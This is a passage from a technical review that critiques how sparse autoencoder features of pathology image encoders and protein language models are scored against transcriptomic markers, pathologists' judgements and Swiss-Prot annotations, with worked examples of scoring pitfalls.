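For every group and identity, Vilars and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation $\rho(g,s)$ over the patches where at least one of the two is above zero. Leaving out the patches where both are zero can greatly lower the correlation. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patches, a group and an identity are both on in 50, only the group is on in 25, only the identity is on in another 25, and "on" always means 1. The correlation is 0.64 over all patches but −0.33 over the 100 active ones. Real values vary in size, so a group can still score well by rising and falling with the identity. For antibody-secreting plasma cells, Virchow's correlation was 0.52 and PLUTO's best feature reached 0.70, but these are different kinds of score, so the gap is not evidence that Virchow represents the cells less well.

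The penalty for following other cell types starts from the correlation that co-occurrence alone would produce. If a group consisted of identity $s$ plus unrelated noise, its correlation with another identity $s'$ would be $\rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)$. BioScore treats only the excess above this level as evidence that the group follows $s'$ too. The impurity is the root mean square of the excesses over all other identities $S'_s$ that share a section with $s$:

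$$U(g,s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S'_s|}\sum_{s' \in S'_s} \big[\rho(g,s') - \rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)\big]_+^2}$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The quality of a match is

$$Q(g,s) = \rho(g,s) - 3\,U(g,s)$$

and each identity gets the group with the highest quality. In this invented example, plasma cells and T cells correlate with each other at 0.5, and there are no other identities.

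| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with plasma cells | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with T cells | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| T-cell correlation expected from co-occurrence | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.17 |
| Quality for plasma cells | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Group B has the higher correlation with plasma cells, but group A gets the match.

The penalty is weaker in a large panel. If 25 other identities shared a section with plasma cells and group B followed only T cells too closely, group B's impurity would be 0.17 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.034, and its quality would be 0.56. Group A would still score higher, but only slightly, so a group that represents exactly two cell types can get a good score.

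Noise in the transcripts causes the opposite problem. Suppose a feature tracks the true number of plasma cells perfectly, the plasma-cell score correlates with that number at 0.8, and the T-cell score correlates with it at 0.5. If the errors are independent, the two scores correlate with each other at 0.4. The feature's expected correlation with the T-cell score is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, but its actual correlation is 0.5, so a perfect feature is penalized. This could lower the scores of immune cells in particular, since they often occur together.

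In practice the penalty mostly affects which group gets matched. Without it, the 52 identities match 34 to 43 distinct groups, depending on the encoder, because several immune cells often match the same group. With it, they match 46 to 51. Vilars and colleagues chose the weight of 3 because the number of distinct groups levels off there. The penalty hardly affects the ranking of encoders. They measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by all pairs. The rankings with and without the penalty have a $\tau$ of 0.96, which means that only one of the 55 pairs of encoders changes order.

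### The ranking and its stability

An encoder's BioScore is its average quality over the identities, weighted so that five classes of cells count equally. The table also gives results for a supervised probe and for principal components (the directions along which the embedding varies most) scored in place of autoencoder groups.

| Encoder | Trained on | BioScore | Probe (27 identities) | BioScore with principal components |
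|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | Pathology | 0.371 | 0.537 | 0.165 |
| H-Optimus-1 | Pathology | 0.369 | 0.513 | 0.206 |
| UNI2 | Pathology | 0.361 | 0.509 | 0.197 |
| Virchow2 | Pathology | 0.356 | 0.512 | 0.184 |
| UNI | Pathology | 0.356 | 0.484 | 0.158 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Pathology | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.155 |
| Phikon-v2 | Pathology | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.169 |
| CHIEF | Pathology | 0.299 | 0.436 | 0.123 |
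| DINOv3-L | Natural images | 0.232 | 0.346 | 0.092 |
| DINOv2-L | Natural images | 0.223 | 0.344 | 0.054 |
| CLIP | Natural images | 0.214 | 0.333 | 0.064 |

The pathology models score from 0.299 to 0.371 and the natural-image models from 0.214 to 0.232. This gap is much larger than the variation between training runs. Vilars and colleagues trained five autoencoders per encoder from different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the score was only 0.003 to 0.014. They also halved and doubled the number of features and the number active at once, and the new rankings agreed with the original at a $\tau$ of 0.89 to 1.00.

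The order of the leading models is less certain. The top six score within 0.017 of one another, and their order varies between seeds. With patches half as wide at twice the magnification, UNI2 came first instead of Virchow, and every encoder's score fell.

Results for single identities are even less stable. CHIEF's score for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 over the five seeds, apparently because only some autoencoders learned a dedicated feature for them. This affects the overall score because these cells carry a lot of weight. The 31 immune identities share one fifth of the total weight, and so do the three identities in the class that contains the pancreatic cells, so each of those three counts about ten times as much as T cells. The pancreatic cells account for more than a third of the difference in overall score between Virchow and CHIEF.

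### Comparison with a supervised probe

Vilars and colleagues also trained probes to predict each identity's score from the whole embedding, reduced to 256 principal components. They held out one section at a time and trained on the rest, so an identity had to be clearly present on at least two sections. Of the 52 identities, 27 met this requirement.

On these 27, the two methods rank the encoders similarly, with a $\tau$ of 0.82. They order five of the 55 encoder pairs differently. But 24 of the pairs compare a pathology model with a natural-image model, where the difference is easy to detect. Among the eight pathology models, $\tau$ is 0.71.

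The probe correlates more strongly with the identities, averaging 0.33 to 0.54 depending on the encoder, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the matched groups. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the probe's correlation covers all patches, including the empty ones. Some of it is probably real, since the autoencoder may have spread information over many groups.

The two methods often disagree on single identities. Vilars and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked the eight pathology models for each identity. The median rank correlation is 0.26 in their full results (0.33 in their main text), and it is negative for 10 of the 27 identities. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because there are only eight models and several are nearly equal, so a few small changes can reverse a ranking. BioScore's own rankings on a single identity agree at a $\tau$ of only 0.52 between seeds.

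Other disagreements are too large for that. For T cells, the probe reaches 0.83 to 0.90 on pathology models and 0.74 to 0.76 on natural-image models, while the matched groups show almost no difference between the two families. For the pancreatic cells, Virchow's matched group reaches 0.71 and its probe only 0.29. One group can probably beat a probe that uses the whole embedding because the probe is tested on a section it was not trained on, whereas BioScore picks the best of 3,000 groups on the same sections that it then scores. Giving every encoder 3,000 candidates makes the effect of chance in that search more equal across encoders but does not remove it.

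### What a low score can mean

A low BioScore is weak evidence that a model does not represent a cell type. For macrophages that reside permanently in tissue, Phikon-v2's matched group has a correlation of only 0.10, compared with 0.48 for UNI2's, yet the probe reaches 0.24 on Phikon-v2 and 0.13 on UNI2. No encoder has a group that correlates with mast cells (immune cells involved in allergy) above 0.07, but the probe reaches 0.26 on H-Optimus-1.

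A single direction can have a higher quality than every group. For natural killer cells with the marker CD56, UNI2's best group has a quality of 0.01, while its best principal component has 0.17. The embedding here contains a signal that the autoencoder did not isolate.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the autoencoder. BioScore uses one embedding per patch, and Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect it much. *CellPath-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. Image encoders compute a grid of embeddings within each patch before condensing it into one. Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes on embeddings from 30 models to classify individual cells, using either the part of the grid at the cell's nucleus or the average over the whole patch. The data came from 25 Xenium sections with about 7.1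 million cells.

The nucleus version scored higher than the patch average for every model. H-Optimus-1's F1, averaged over nine cell classes, was 36.7% at the nucleus and 27.0% with the patch average. On the researchers' summary measure, the advantage ranged from 4.6 to 10.1 percentage points across models. This shows that averaging over a patch hides information about cell types. It does not isolate what the model encodes about the cell itself, because the embedding at a nucleus also draws on its surroundings.

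How much it hides depends on the model, so the choice of embedding can change a ranking. Prov-GigaPath is close to the best models in BioScore and with the patch averages of Zhao and colleagues, but at the nucleus it ranks 23rd of 30 on the nine-class task. The split between pathology and natural-image models is also less clean in their larger selection. At the nucleus, DINOv3 beats four pathology models that Vilars and colleagues did not test.

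Noise in the measured transcripts may also contribute to poor correlations. *Predicting Single-Cell Spatial Gene Expression from H&E using Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that linear probes predicted gene expression better for small regions than for single cells, and that accuracy fell for genes with sparser expression. Counts of zero or one transcript are noisy, so predictions would correlate poorly with them even if the model represented a rare cell very well.

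To conclude that a model does not represent a cell type, researchers would need to see the probe fail too, preferably at the nucleus, and to know that the markers were measured well enough for a good model to succeed. Another encoder's success on the same cell type and sections would be good evidence that they were.

### How good the labels are

BioScore's labels are much more independent of the image than cell counts from an image model are. An unusually dark stain cannot change a transcript count, because the instrument reads the RNA before anyone stains the section. Most errors in the transcripts or their alignment with the image should therefore lower the scores.

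Such errors occur. Hallinan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of off-target probe binding affecting 10x Genomics Xenium gene panels*, searched for probes that also fit the transcripts of other genes. On a breast panel of 313 genes, they found at least 14 whose probes could bind to another protein-coding gene. For one of them, APOBEC3B, Xenium showed high expression in a tumour where two other methods detected none. The list also includes TPSAB1, one of BioScore's three mast cell markers. The other genes its probes fit belong to the same family and are also active in mast cells, so this error probably does little harm. It would be more serious if a marker's probes also fit a gene active in a different cell type.

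The choice of identities is less independent than the transcripts. Vilars and colleagues kept only signatures with strong hotspots on the scoring sections, and merged those whose maps there correlated at 0.6 or more. A signature for mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, was lost in this merging because its map matched that of ovarian cancer. A stricter or looser threshold would have produced between 24 and 93 sets of signatures. A pathologist also checked that the resulting maps looked plausible on the stained images. None of these steps used the encoders' scores, so they do not obviously favour one encoder. However, the steps favour cell types that form clear patches of their own, and the average score is a poor measure of how well models represent other cell types.

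The panel also lacks fibroblasts and hepatocytes (the main cells of the liver) because their main markers, COL1A2 and ALB, were on none of the gene panels. BioScore therefore cannot show whether other models represent fibroblasts better than PLUTO seemed to. In addition, a group that responds to both muscle cells and nearby fibroblasts is not penalized for the fibroblasts. Immune cells make up 31 of the 52 identities because gene panels usually include their markers.

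Differences between slides are another concern. When Giraud-Sauveur and colleagues clustered the cells of four skin sections together, using the 47 genes measured in all four, the clusters mostly reflected which slide a cell came from. BioScore pools patches from different sections, so a group that recognises one slide's organ or stain could correlate with a cell type that is abundant on that slide and scarce on the others. Computing the correlation within each section would reveal this.

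The autoencoders also had an advantage, because their training slides included all 27 scoring sections. They were trained without labels, but they could have learned features specific to those sections. Every encoder had the same advantage, so the ranking is probably fair, though the scores might be lower on new slides.

CellPath-Bench has a subtler form of dependence. Zhao and colleagues used existing single-cell data to help assign cell types from the transcripts. They then ranked 52 candidate sections by how well these labels agreed with the predictions of an image model, CellViT++, and kept the top 25. This removes badly aligned or mislabelled sections, but it may also remove tissue where cells are hard to recognise by appearance, which would make the models look better than they are.

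Transcripts can also serve as a reference for larger structures. In *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Spatial Domain Understanding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 42 slides with spatial gene data to test how well 19 encoders divide tissue into regions. A model could score well on regions but poorly on cells, because it can recognise a region by its overall texture.

### Ranking methods instead of models

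BioScore uses a fixed interpretability method to rank models. To judge autoencoders themselves, researchers would have to apply several methods to the same encoder.

Vilars and colleagues partly did this with the principal components in the table above. They used 768 components per encoder and split each into its positive and negative half, which gave 1,536 candidates. These scored 0.14 on average over the 11 encoders, compared with 0.32 for the autoencoder groups. The number of candidates does not explain the difference, because with only 1,000 groups the autoencoders still averaged 0.28.

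This result is encouraging for autoencoders, but the scoring rule may favour them. BioScore's correlation leaves out patches where both the group and the identity are zero. A half-component is active on many patches and an autoencoder group usually on few, so the two methods are scored on different sets of patches. The researchers also chose the number of groups and the penalty weight by looking at how autoencoder groups behaved.

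A fair comparison would score every method on all patches, with the same number of candidates and similar sparsity, and include random directions as a control. Researchers would choose each match on some sections and score it on sections from different patients, keeping the scoring sections out of the autoencoder's training. They would repeat the comparison on several encoders, since a method that suits Virchow might not suit CHIEF.

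## Pathologists' judgements compared with diagnostic labels

Much of what pathologists look for in tissue, such as the shape of a gland, does not correspond to a cell count or a short list of marker genes. To test whether a feature responds to such a pattern, researchers can compare its activations with the images' diagnostic labels, or ask pathologists what they see in the images that activate it most. *Histoscope* (Hossain, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same features, and the results often conflicted.

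### Two verdicts on 88 features

Hossain and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on UNI embeddings of bowel tissue images from SPIDER-colorectal, a dataset with diagnostic classes. UNI is one of the encoders in the BioScore ranking. According to the autoencoder's distribution page, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, it turns UNI's 1,024 numbers per patch into 49,152 features and keeps the 250 most active.

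Their inspection tool, Histoscope, ranks features by how selective they are for one diagnostic class. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, sort the patches from strongest to weakest activation and work down the list, noting the precision $P_n$ and recall $R_n$ at each step. The AUPRC is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

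A feature scores 1 if it ranks every patch of the class above all other patches. An unrelated feature scores about the fraction of all patches that belong to the class.

Histoscope labelled features monosemantic if they were selective for one class and polysemantic otherwise. Two pathologists then judged image panels for the features in a blinded review.

| Histoscope's label | Pathologists: monosemantic | Pathologists: not monosemantic | Total |
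|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Polysemantic | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Total | 82 | 6 | 88 |

If the pathologists are right, every "monosemantic" label was correct, but the tool gave that label to only 50 of the 82 monosemantic features, a recall of 61%. Its "polysemantic" label was correct for 6 of 38 features, or 16%. The share of these features judged to have a single meaning is 57% using the diagnostic classes and 93% using the pathologists' judgements.

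The tool's labels still carry some information, because all six features that the pathologists rejected were among the 38 it labelled polysemantic. If the labels were unrelated to the pathologists' judgements, this would happen about once in 200 times.

### Labels of the wrong size

Hossain and colleagues found that most of the 32 disputed features responded to a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes. Mucus, for example, can appear in healthy bowel lining and in some cancers. A feature that responded only to mucus could not be selective for one diagnosis, even though it would have a single meaning.

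The effect on the score is easy to calculate for a hypothetical case with features that are either on or off and 1,000 patches, 100 in each of ten classes.

| What the feature responds to | Best AUPRC for any class |
|---|---|
| A pattern in every patch of one class | 1.00 |
| A pattern in every patch of two classes | 0.50 |
| A pattern in every patch of three classes | 0.33 |
| A pattern in a fifth of one class and nowhere else | 0.28 |
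| Nothing related to the classes | about 0.10 |

The first four features are equally monosemantic. The second and third score lower because the diagnostic classes are narrower than the feature, and the fourth because its class is broader. Improving the autoencoder would not raise these scores unless it learned diagnoses instead of visible patterns.

AUPRC is still a sensible way to find features that help with diagnosis, but a low value is not evidence that a feature mixes several meanings. To test whether a feature does, researchers need labels for the patterns themselves.

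### How much a pathologist's approval proves

The pathologists may also have been too generous. Patches of bowel tissue have a lot in common, and someone who looks for a shared theme in a dozen of them will probably find one. Suppose that reviewers accept a share $s$ of the panels that really show one pattern and a share $q$ of those that don't. If they accept a share $a$ overall, the share of panels that really show one pattern is

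$$p = \frac{a - q}{s - q}$$

The reviewers accepted 82 of 88 panels. Assuming they accept every good panel ($s = 1$), the estimated share of good panels is 93% if they never accept a bad one ($q = 0$), 86% if they accept half of the bad ones, and about two thirds if they accept 80% of them. Researchers can estimate $q$ by slipping in panels of unrelated images.

Histoscope chose the 50 features it called monosemantic because they respond mainly to one diagnostic class, so their panels should look fairly uniform anyway. Twelve random patches of muscle would also seem to share a theme. Random images from a single class would therefore be a better control than random images from the whole dataset, which would be too easy. A shared theme is more impressive in the 32 disputed features, because nobody selected them for responding to one class.

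The approval rate for the 88 features is higher than the 82% that Hossain and colleagues report for all panels, so the overall figure must include other panels or count the judgements differently. Twelve further panels with no approvals would bring the rate to exactly 82%. If those were control panels, rejecting them would be good evidence that the pathologists didn't approve everything, but if they were real features, the autoencoder would look somewhat worse.

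*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) explains the decisions of slide classifiers with terms from a bank of tissue descriptions, and compares the results with descriptions curated by pathologists. Explanations spread over many terms did no better than a random baseline, though without that baseline they might have seemed to work. Explanations limited to a few terms recovered a substantial part of the known morphology.

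### What the experts saw and what they had to decide

Three other projects relied on experts in different ways. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents PICASSO, an atlas of 40,960 features from the encoder Virchow2, built using slides of 32 cancer types. *CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examines a model of single blood cells. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) covers prostate cancer.

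| Study | Experts | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Two pathologists | Judge whether a feature is monosemantic | Yes for 82 of 88 |
| Kim and colleagues | Two pathologists | Name the pattern that a feature's top images share, then check it on generated images | General approval, no count |
| Dasdelen and colleagues, first review | One specialist in blood cells | Judge whether 50 sampled features are meaningful | General approval, no count |
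| Dasdelen and colleagues, second review | Experts, number not given | Judge whether features are specific to a type of leukaemia | Yes for 32 of 50 and 10 of 50 |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Three pathologists per tissue sample | Outline patterns in tissue without seeing any features | 69 features named |

The task given to pathologists can determine the result. Kim and colleagues asked theirs to identify a common, dominant pattern, which presupposes that there is one. Two of the paper's authors did the annotating, and the main text and methods do not include the number of features they rejected. A general statement that experts recognised the features, like the pathologist's check of BioScore's maps, can rule out obvious nonsense but cannot establish how many features are good.

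In their second review, Dasdelen and colleagues picked the 50 features most characteristic of each of two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, based on activation counts, and asked experts whether each feature was specific to its subtype. The experts recognised 32 of the 50 as specific for one subtype, but only 10 of the 50 for the other. The remaining 40 may still show a clear pattern that also occurs in other diseases, a pattern that specialists have not learned to associate with this subtype, or some peculiarity of the patients in the dataset.

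The results also depend on which features were sampled. Dasdelen and colleagues drew their first 50 features from the 2,900 or so, out of 49,152, with high average activation. The 88 features in the Histoscope table make up less than 0.2% of its dictionary. We can't tell from either study what share of all features is meaningful.

Reviewers also usually see only the patches that activate a feature most strongly. If a feature is active in 10,000 patches, a panel of 20 shows 0.2% of them, and the feature could respond to something else in patches that activate it less strongly. Panels that sample the whole range of activation would reveal this.

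Kim and colleagues also consider top images insufficient, in their case because tissue is complicated and the important difference may be subtle. They therefore trained an image generator to turn embeddings back into tissue images. They raised one feature step by step, held the others constant, and let the pathologists watch what changed. In a model that predicts mutations of the gene EGFR in lung cancer, the top images of two influential features both showed "hobnailing", where tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. But in the generated images, raising the first feature added tumour and surrounding tissue in general, while raising the second mainly changed the gland lining, whose cells became longer and darker.

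However, the generator learned from real tissue, so it may draw two things that nearly always occur together there even when the feature represents only one. This is hard to resolve for another PICASSO feature, whose images contain more lymphocytes and more tumour cells with large, dark nuclei as its activation rises. A pathologist could call this one pattern (lymphocytes near a tumour) and judge the feature monosemantic, or call it two patterns and judge the feature polysemantic.

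Kim and colleagues tested one interpretation without relying on pathologists' judgements. They trained a tumour classifier on images where tissue folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on images where folds occurred with tumours. The classifier detected 99% of tumours in data like its training set, but only 61% in the test images. Switching off five features identified as responding to folds raised detection to 95%. This is strong evidence that the five features carry information about folds, although the researchers had found them with the help of 2,000 patches labelled for folds rather than by interpreting each feature.

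### Agreement between experts

When two people review the same panels, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected if each gave the same proportion of yes answers at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the Histoscope table, the tool and the pathologists agree on 64% of features, but chance alone would give 56%, so $\kappa$ is only 0.18. Kappa can be low even when two reviewers agree often, if both approve nearly everything. If each accepts 93 of 100 panels and they agree on 90, $\kappa$ is 0.23. Researchers should therefore report the full table of answers, which would show whether two reviewers reject the same features.

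Like cell counts, diagnostic labels can be imprecise. In *An international inter-rater agreement study in the challenging diagnosis of squamous dysplasia*, ten pathologists assessed possible precancerous changes in the oesophagus. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.6 for high-grade changes but below 0.2 for low-grade ones. Even a feature that identified low-grade changes perfectly would score poorly against such labels.

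For prostate cancer, Zafeiriou and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 to 0.84 between pathologists, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. These kappas are for the overall grade of a biopsy. Two pathologists can agree on the grade and still disagree about which glands justify it, so the kappas don't measure how reliable the names of individual features are.

### Asking experts to label the tissue first

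Pathologists grade prostate cancer as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5 based on how its glands are arranged, with 5 the most abnormal. Each pattern can include several distinct structures. Pattern 4, for instance, includes cribriform glands, which have holes like a sieve. A model feature that detects cribriform glands would therefore only partly match the label "pattern 4". Zafeiriou and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using 1,015 tissue samples in which pathologists had outlined nine kinds of structure.

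The researchers first trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies, without using labels. They then continued its training on 812 of the outlined samples, while also training a small predictor for each structure to estimate what share of the three pathologists had marked each spot. A penalty limited how many features each predictor could use. After training, 69 features remained in the sets for the six structures with enough examples.

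The pathologists never saw the features, so they could not read patterns into them. However, the labels helped shape the features, so some of the agreement between them is a product of training. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore scored each sample with a version of the autoencoder trained without any samples from the same panel of pathologists. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random spot with the structure gets a higher value than a random spot without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

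| Structure | Features in set | AUROC of the set | Features most associated with this structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 20 of 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 10 of 17 |
| Cords of cells | 15 | 0.949 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 0.943 | 3 of 12 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour nests) | 5 | 0.719 | 1 of 5 |

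The set for solid groups has one of the best scores, yet only 3 of its 12 features are associated more closely with solid groups than with any other structure. It shares most of its features with the set for cords, because the two structures often occur together in the pathologists' outlines. A good score for a set therefore doesn't justify naming each of its features after the structure.

The choice of comparison images also affects the measured performance. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform set reached an AUROC of 0.849 over all patches, but 0.789 among patches of pattern 4 alone, where the task was to distinguish cribriform glands from similar structures.

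Zafeiriou and colleagues also checked whether their grading network uses the named features. Switching off the features for pattern 3 removed 98% of the network's pattern 3 calls, and switching off those for pattern 5 removed 90% of its pattern 5 calls. On a subset of 100 slides, they also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, and no set reduced the calls by more than 15%. The random sets matched the named ones in size and in how often their features fire, but not in how strongly they fire. Since the 69 named features carry about 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue, part of the difference may come from removing more signal.

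About half of the pattern 4 calls remained after the removal, which Zafeiriou and colleagues attribute to unnamed features. Glomeruloid glands, which also belong to pattern 4, had no separate set because too few spots in the training samples had that label from at least two pathologists.

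## Protein database annotations and the labels they miss

Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of the UniProt database, records which amino acids in a protein form a binding site, a short motif or a domain (a larger unit that usually folds on its own). In *InterPLM* (preprint 2024, Nature Methods 2025), Simon and Zou used these records as their reference for interpreting the protein model ESM-2. Later studies copied or adapted their scoring.

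### How InterPLM scores a feature

Simon and Zou worked mainly with the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. They trained an autoencoder on each of its six layers, with 10,240 features per layer, and compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. The concepts range from disulfide bonds, which join two sulfur atoms, to whole kinase domains.

To decide when a feature counts as on, the researchers divided its activations by their maximum over 50,000 proteins and tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each feature-concept pair, they kept the threshold with the highest F1.

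This search covers about 22 million combinations of feature, concept and threshold per layer. To filter out chance matches, pairs were chosen on a random half of the proteins and tested on the other half. A feature counts as matched if its F1 with some concept exceeds 0.5 in both halves.

They calculate precision per amino acid, but for recall they count domains:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all domains}}$$

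One correctly marked amino acid is therefore enough to find a domain of any length.

### Credit for marking part of a domain

Measuring recall per domain instead of per amino acid greatly raises the scores of features that are narrower than their label. One feature fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which belong to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It fires in all 45 of these domains in the test proteins, with perfect precision. Because the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, its recall per amino acid is only 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. When recall is measured per domain, recall and F1 are both 1.0.

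The adjustment is reasonable if the aim is to find features that detect a kind of domain. A biologist looking for tyrosine recombinases could rely on this feature, but its ordinary F1 score would have been too low to keep it because it marks two positions instead of hundreds.

However, the adjusted score does not measure how much of the domain a feature covers, so a perfect score does not justify the name "tyrosine recombinase domain". The feature might represent a small arrangement of amino acids that happens to occur only in these enzymes. Simon and Zou also describe three features that fire on different parts of the kinase binding site, which the label "protein kinase" does not distinguish. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) found in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* that features with the same database label can respond to differently shaped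 stretches of the protein chain.

The rule also favours long labels. Setlur and colleagues found that features of the same small ESM-2 typically fire on about 1% of a protein's amino acids. A feature that fired on a random 1% would hit a stretch of $L$ amino acids at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^L$$

A feature that fires on a random 1% of amino acids has a 95% chance of hitting a domain of 300 amino acids at least once, but only a 10% chance of hitting a motif of ten. If one hit counts as finding the domain, recall is almost automatic for long domains, and only precision can reveal a poor match. But when recall is 1, F1 exceeds 0.5 once precision exceeds one third, so a feature can score above 0.5 even if nearly two thirds of the amino acids it marks lie outside the domain.

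Three related features count as matches for the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membranes of bacteria. Their F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring feature is specific to these receptors. The other two also activate on other barrel proteins, so "beta barrel" would be a more accurate name for them. If these two have perfect recall, their precision is about 0.66 and 0.44.

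Combining two units in one score can also hide errors. For example, a feature might mark all 300 amino acids of each of the ten domains in a dataset, plus one amino acid in each of 1,000 unrelated proteins. Its precision is 0.75 (3,000 of 4,000 amino acids), its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.86, although 99% of the proteins it marks lack the domain.

Researchers could report both kinds of recall, along with the share of proteins in which the feature fires wrongly. They could also align the domains and check whether the feature marks the same position in each. The recombinase feature would probably pass this test, while a feature that hit long domains by chance would fail.

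Even a precise label may not reveal what a feature does inside the model. Simon and Zou compared the three features that best matched the amino acid glycine (F1 scores up to 0.995) with three that fire on glycines repeated at every third position, as in collagen. They increased the activation of each set at a single glycine in a short sequence and measured the model's prediction for a hidden amino acid three positions later. Increasing the periodic features made the model more likely to predict glycine there, while the best glycine detectors affected only the position where they were increased. A glycine label could not have shown this difference, though the experiment used only a few short sequences.

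### Features against neurons

In the best layer, Simon and Zou found 2,548 features that matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the 320 neurons (the raw embedding dimensions). The features covered 143 distinct concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 features instead of 2,548.

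There are 32 times as many autoencoder features as neurons, so the raw counts exaggerate the autoencoder's advantage. Of the features, 25% matched, compared with 14% of the neurons. We would expect about 80 matches among 320 features drawn at random from the best layer, less than twice the number for neurons.

Counting concepts avoids rewarding the autoencoder for having many features that match the same domain, but a larger set of features still has more chances to match each concept. It would be fairer to draw many random sets of 320 features and count how many concepts each set covers, and to test both ends of each neuron's range. The researchers counted a neuron as on only when its value was high, so they would have missed any neuron that signals a concept with a strongly negative value.

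As a negative control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weights and biases, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained new autoencoders on the resulting embeddings. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. A shuffled network still receives a different input for each amino acid, so it can preserve their identities without having learned any biology.

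This result is strong evidence that the matches depend on ESM-2's training. The shuffled model had as many candidate features and got no matches, so a large set of features is not enough by itself. It also had good amino-acid detectors, so knowing which amino acid is at a position is apparently not enough to reach an F1 of 0.5 on any of the concepts. The researchers tried 20 autoencoders per layer for the real model and six for the shuffled one, and picked the best by concept scores, but this is unlikely to explain a difference between thousands and zero.

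The control does not measure how much the autoencoder adds to the trained embeddings, because shuffling destroys the neurons' information too. To measure that, researchers would need to score 10,240 random directions in the real model's embeddings, similar to the rotation Bau and colleagues used on image networks.

### Larger models and other ways of scoring

A small model may lack many of the concepts. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 and found matching features for 233 of 476 concepts. The 8-million-parameter version had matches for 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. All of these autoencoders had 20,480 features, so the larger model's higher count did not come from having more candidate features.

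The results differ greatly by concept type. The table shows how many concepts had a matching feature when Parsan and colleagues used TopK autoencoders.

| Type of concept | Total | 3-billion model | 8-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 195 (76%) | 72 (28%) |
| Regions | 55 | 20 (36%) | 13 (24%) |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| Motifs | 37 | 5 (14%) | 3 (8%) |

Domains score highest in both models, as expected from a rule that makes recall easy for long labels. They may also be easier to recognise because they contain more conserved amino acids. To separate these two explanations, one could cut long domains into short pieces and check whether features detect the pieces as reliably as they detect motifs. This would be a better test than recalculating the table with recall per amino acid, which would penalise narrow features in long domains.

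The number of matched concepts depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. For the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, Simon and Zou found 143 of 433 concepts, while Parsan and colleagues found no more than 95 of 476. The two teams used different autoencoders and concept lists, and Simon and Zou chose their autoencoders by how well they matched Swiss-Prot. We should therefore compare models within a study rather than across studies.

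In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) scored whole proteins instead of single amino acids. They used the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 and took their labels from InterPro, a database that combines several catalogues of protein families and domains. For each feature, they looked up the family of the protein that activated it most, then tested whether the feature's activation could identify other members of that family. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 exceeded 0.7.

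This procedure tests only one family per feature, so chance matches are less likely than in a search through hundreds of labels. But the choice of family depends on a single protein. If that protein is unusual, the feature may fail even though it matches another family well. The score also ignores where in the protein the feature fires. Adams and colleagues describe a feature for the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that destroy antibiotics such as penicillin. A feature that fired somewhere else in every beta-lactamase would get the same score.

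In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) compared features of whole-protein embeddings with Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. These terms form a hierarchy, so a feature that matches "protein kinase activity" will also partly match the broader "kinase activity". Counting associated terms can therefore count the same finding more than once.

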